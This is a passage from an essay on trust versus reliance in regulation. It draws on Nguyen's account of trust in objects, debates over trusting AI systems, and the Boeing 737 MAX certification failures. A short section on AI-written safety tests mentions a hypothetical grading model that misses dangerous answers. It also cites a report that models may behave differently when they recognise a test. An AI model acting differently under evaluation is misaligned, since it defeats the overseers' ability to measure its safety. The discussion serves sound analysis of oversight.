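Before then, the regulator can look for gaps in the law, where a developer can stay silent without penalty. California's SB 53, for example, generally doesn't require a developer to report that it lost control of a model if nobody was hurt. Suppose the regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be conscientious or merely afraid. It expects a conscientious developer to report such an incident 90% of the time, and one that is merely afraid to report it 30% of the time. If the developer reports the incident, the probability that it is conscientious rises from 50% to 75%. If the regulator later learns from someone else that the developer kept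 quiet, the probability falls to 12.5%.

The distinction is hard to apply while the penalty lasts, but it still exists and will matter if the legislature repeals the law.

### Ropes, instruments and AI models

Nearly all the accounts so far assume that people trust only other people, or perhaps organisations. Nguyen thinks there is another kind of trust, which people can also have in objects. In his sense, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Someone with this attitude tends to accept immediately that the thing will work, and to resist questions about whether to go on accepting it. Strong evidence can overcome both tendencies, so a climber who sees that her rope is fraying will stop trusting it.

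Nguyen contrasts an experienced climber, who gives no thought to the rope, with a beginner who hangs from the same rope and worries. The beginner may have read that modern ropes almost never break, and is already relying on one to stay alive, but lacks the unquestioning attitude. One way to develop it is to jump off repeatedly from a little above the last anchor point until falling becomes boring.

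Nguyen also takes people literally when they say they were betrayed by their memory, or by the ground in an earthquake. In his view, people feel betrayed when something they had made part of their functioning stops working with them. He agrees that a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, but says people react much more sharply when their car's steering fails. So he can explain, without mentioning promises, why the owner of the vase doesn't feel betrayed by the shelf.

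Nguyen offers this as one kind of trust among others, not as a replacement for trust between people. His examples show that reliance can be more or less wholehearted, but they are less convincing about betrayal. A driver whose steering fails may be shocked, but the car doesn't owe her anything. Sanford Goldberg suggests that such complaints are about the people who designed the object. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about the rope's history, not the manufacturer's intentions. That is true of the decision to trust, but if the climber kept the rope too long and it snaps, it is hard to see who has betrayed the climber.

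Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, points out that accounts like Nguyen's disagree with the usual ones about familiar cases. Kant's neighbours are the standard example of reliance without trust, but on Nguyen's kind of account, they came to trust Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Viehoff thinks either concept would work well enough if everyone shared it and knew what they meant by it. He adds that reserving trust for agents also limits people's ability to *distrust* machines, which he considers a neglected drawback.

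Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, give an example where distrusting an AI system seems reasonable. A health insurer uses an AI system to predict customers' future illnesses and set their premiums. A customer might distrust the system even if independent agencies had certified it, because the insurer profits when the system overestimates the risk. Someone who thinks only agents can be distrusted can say that the customer really distrusts the insurer, which seems right in this case.

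Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in the fuller sense. Hatherley argues that people can only rely on one, because it has no goodwill or other motives and can't have obligations. He compares trusting AI with trusting the sun to rise. If an AI system misdiagnosed a patient, who then died, people would blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital rather than the system. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, argues that AI systems have a form of agency, at least to some extent, and can therefore have relationships of trust and distrust with people. In Nickel's middle position, as Viehoff describes it, people can trust a diagnostic system if they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, but they direct any blame at its designer.

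A system that plans and carries out long tasks is not much like the sun. But being able to pursue a goal is different from being able to owe someone an apology, and Hatherley's point about responsibility doesn't depend on the comparison with the sun.

The question is practical when developers use AI models to write or grade safety tests. Suppose a developer has one model write questions about biological weapons and another grade thousands of answers. The grading model wrongly marks dangerous answers as harmless when they use unusual notation, and the developer reports that the tested model is safe. It would be odd to resent the grading model, but the developer chose it and was responsible for checking it. The developer made an honest mistake if it had compared the model's marks with those of human experts and found close agreement, but it was careless if it never compared them. So the regulator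 can rely on the grading model while trusting the developer to have checked it.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, show how to judge such reliance without deciding whether an AI system has beliefs. Among other things, they ask whether the system signals the limits of its competence and whether users can inspect and challenge the basis for its output. A good grading model would therefore flag answers it can't judge and cite the passage each mark is based on, and human reviewers could overrule it.

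Nguyen's account is a useful warning that, after a thousand sensible marks, the developer's staff may stop thinking about the grading model, as climbers stop thinking about their ropes. Climbers can do this safely because ropes rarely fail in normal use. But judging answers from a new and more capable model is a new task for the grading model, and its first thousand marks may be a poor guide to how well it will do. Even a correctly graded test can mislead, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evaluation Differential*.

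The distinction between reliance and trust might be lost only if nothing settles whether an AI system can have commitments. In that case, nothing settles whether someone could be right to count on the system to keep them. Regulators don't need to wait for an answer, because they can require a person or a company to be responsible for each system that contributes to a safety report.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

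In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. In both crashes, false readings triggered it repeatedly.

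The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. It had delegated many of the checks to "authorized representatives", who were Boeing employees allowed to act on the FAA's behalf. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

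In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond in four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

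In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (*Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). It accused the company of deceiving regulators about the 737 Max's software and how much training pilots would need (Fortune, 2024).

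The FAA relied on Boeing, because the officials who approved the change to the manual acted on the supposition that MCAS was still the software they knew about. It is harder to say whether they trusted Boeing. The committee found that the FAA didn't ask enough questions or examine Boeing's answers closely enough, which looks like trust in Nguyen's sense. But officials can fail to ask questions for other reasons. The committee blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it was supposed to oversee, and it described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Those managers had heard the doubts and set them aside, which isn't the same as trusting Boeing.

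People at the FAA also differed in their attitudes. In a draft survey of its safety staff, 43% of respondents thought that it delegated too many certification activities to industry. The delegation itself is the clearest case of trust. The authorized representatives had committed to representing the FAA's interests, and the FAA relied on them to keep that commitment. On Hawley's account, that is trust, provided that the officials involved believed the representatives had this commitment.

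The delegation also created the regress, because some of the people who were supposed to check Boeing worked for Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing held this evidence about its representatives' independence, and the committee got it from a whistleblower.

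According to the committee, the FAA failed to use its full authority, so it could have asked for more. The ten-second test also shows a gap in the law. The committee acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the result with the FAA, and Boeing didn't share it. If a regulator had known about the test and Boeing's silence, it would have learned a lot about whether the company was honest only when the law required it.

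If the Justice Department's charge was right, Boeing deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about something the group was entitled to know, and it owed the FAA an explanation. But if betrayal requires loyalty, Boeing may only have cheated the FAA, because the two were never on the same side. The authorized representatives worked for Boeing but were supposed to take the FAA's side, so they could have betrayed it. It is less clear whether they did. The committee said that not all of their omissions broke FAA rules, and some representatives were under pressure, so it may be fairer to say that they let the FAA down.

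Being deceived doesn't excuse the FAA. It had a duty to the passengers, who couldn't check the software themselves, and it could have done more to discover what Boeing was hiding.

### Recalibration or repair

The Boeing case shows that even where the FAA's attitude is unclear, the distinction still affects which evidence should change a regulator's mind. Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew that their "AOA Disagree" alert, which is meant to tell pilots when the two sensors give different readings, didn't work. Suppose a working alert would have made no difference to either flight. A regulator that only relied on Boeing to predict accidents would then have little reason to revise its estimates, but one that trusted Boeing to disclose defects would have a strong reason to stop trusting it, because Boeing knew about this defect and didn't disclose it.

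An honest design error should make a regulator less confident in the engineers' predictions, perhaps much less, but it doesn't show that they were hiding anything. If the regulator treats every error as a breach of trust, engineers will have less reason to admit their mistakes.

Reliance and trust also call for different responses after a failure. Misplaced reliance calls only for recalibration, or allowing for the error next time, while a broken commitment calls for an explanation or an apology. The table applies this distinction to some of the failures that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described.

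| Failure | What the FAA should doubt afterwards | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers expected pilots to cope with a malfunction in a system that most of them had never heard of | Similar assumptions about pilots, on any aircraft | Recalibration, with new tests on ordinary pilots |
| Boeing kept the ten-second result to itself | Whether Boeing has withheld other results | An explanation, and disclosure of other internal tests |
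| Authorized representatives knew of problems and didn't tell the FAA | Whether people can represent the FAA while working for Boeing | An explanation from the representatives, and a change in who employs or protects them |
| FAA officials approved the change to the manual without knowing about the redesign | The FAA's own procedures | An apology from the FAA to the public, and better communication between its offices |

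How much repair is needed depends on who was at fault. Fortune reports that Boeing blamed two low-level employees for misleading the regulators. According to PubKGroup, the Justice Department also attributed the concealment to specific individuals, concluded that misconduct wasn't pervasive at the company, and didn't require an independent monitor. The House committee's staff, by contrast, described a "culture of concealment".

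At the time, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing if it paid $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of which was a fine, and took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws for three years. If a few people were to blame, removing them might have done much to make Boeing trustworthy again. If the committee was right about the culture, the agreement mainly gave Boeing a reason to behave well for three years, and the FAA would have needed its own evidence that Boeing had changed before that period ended.
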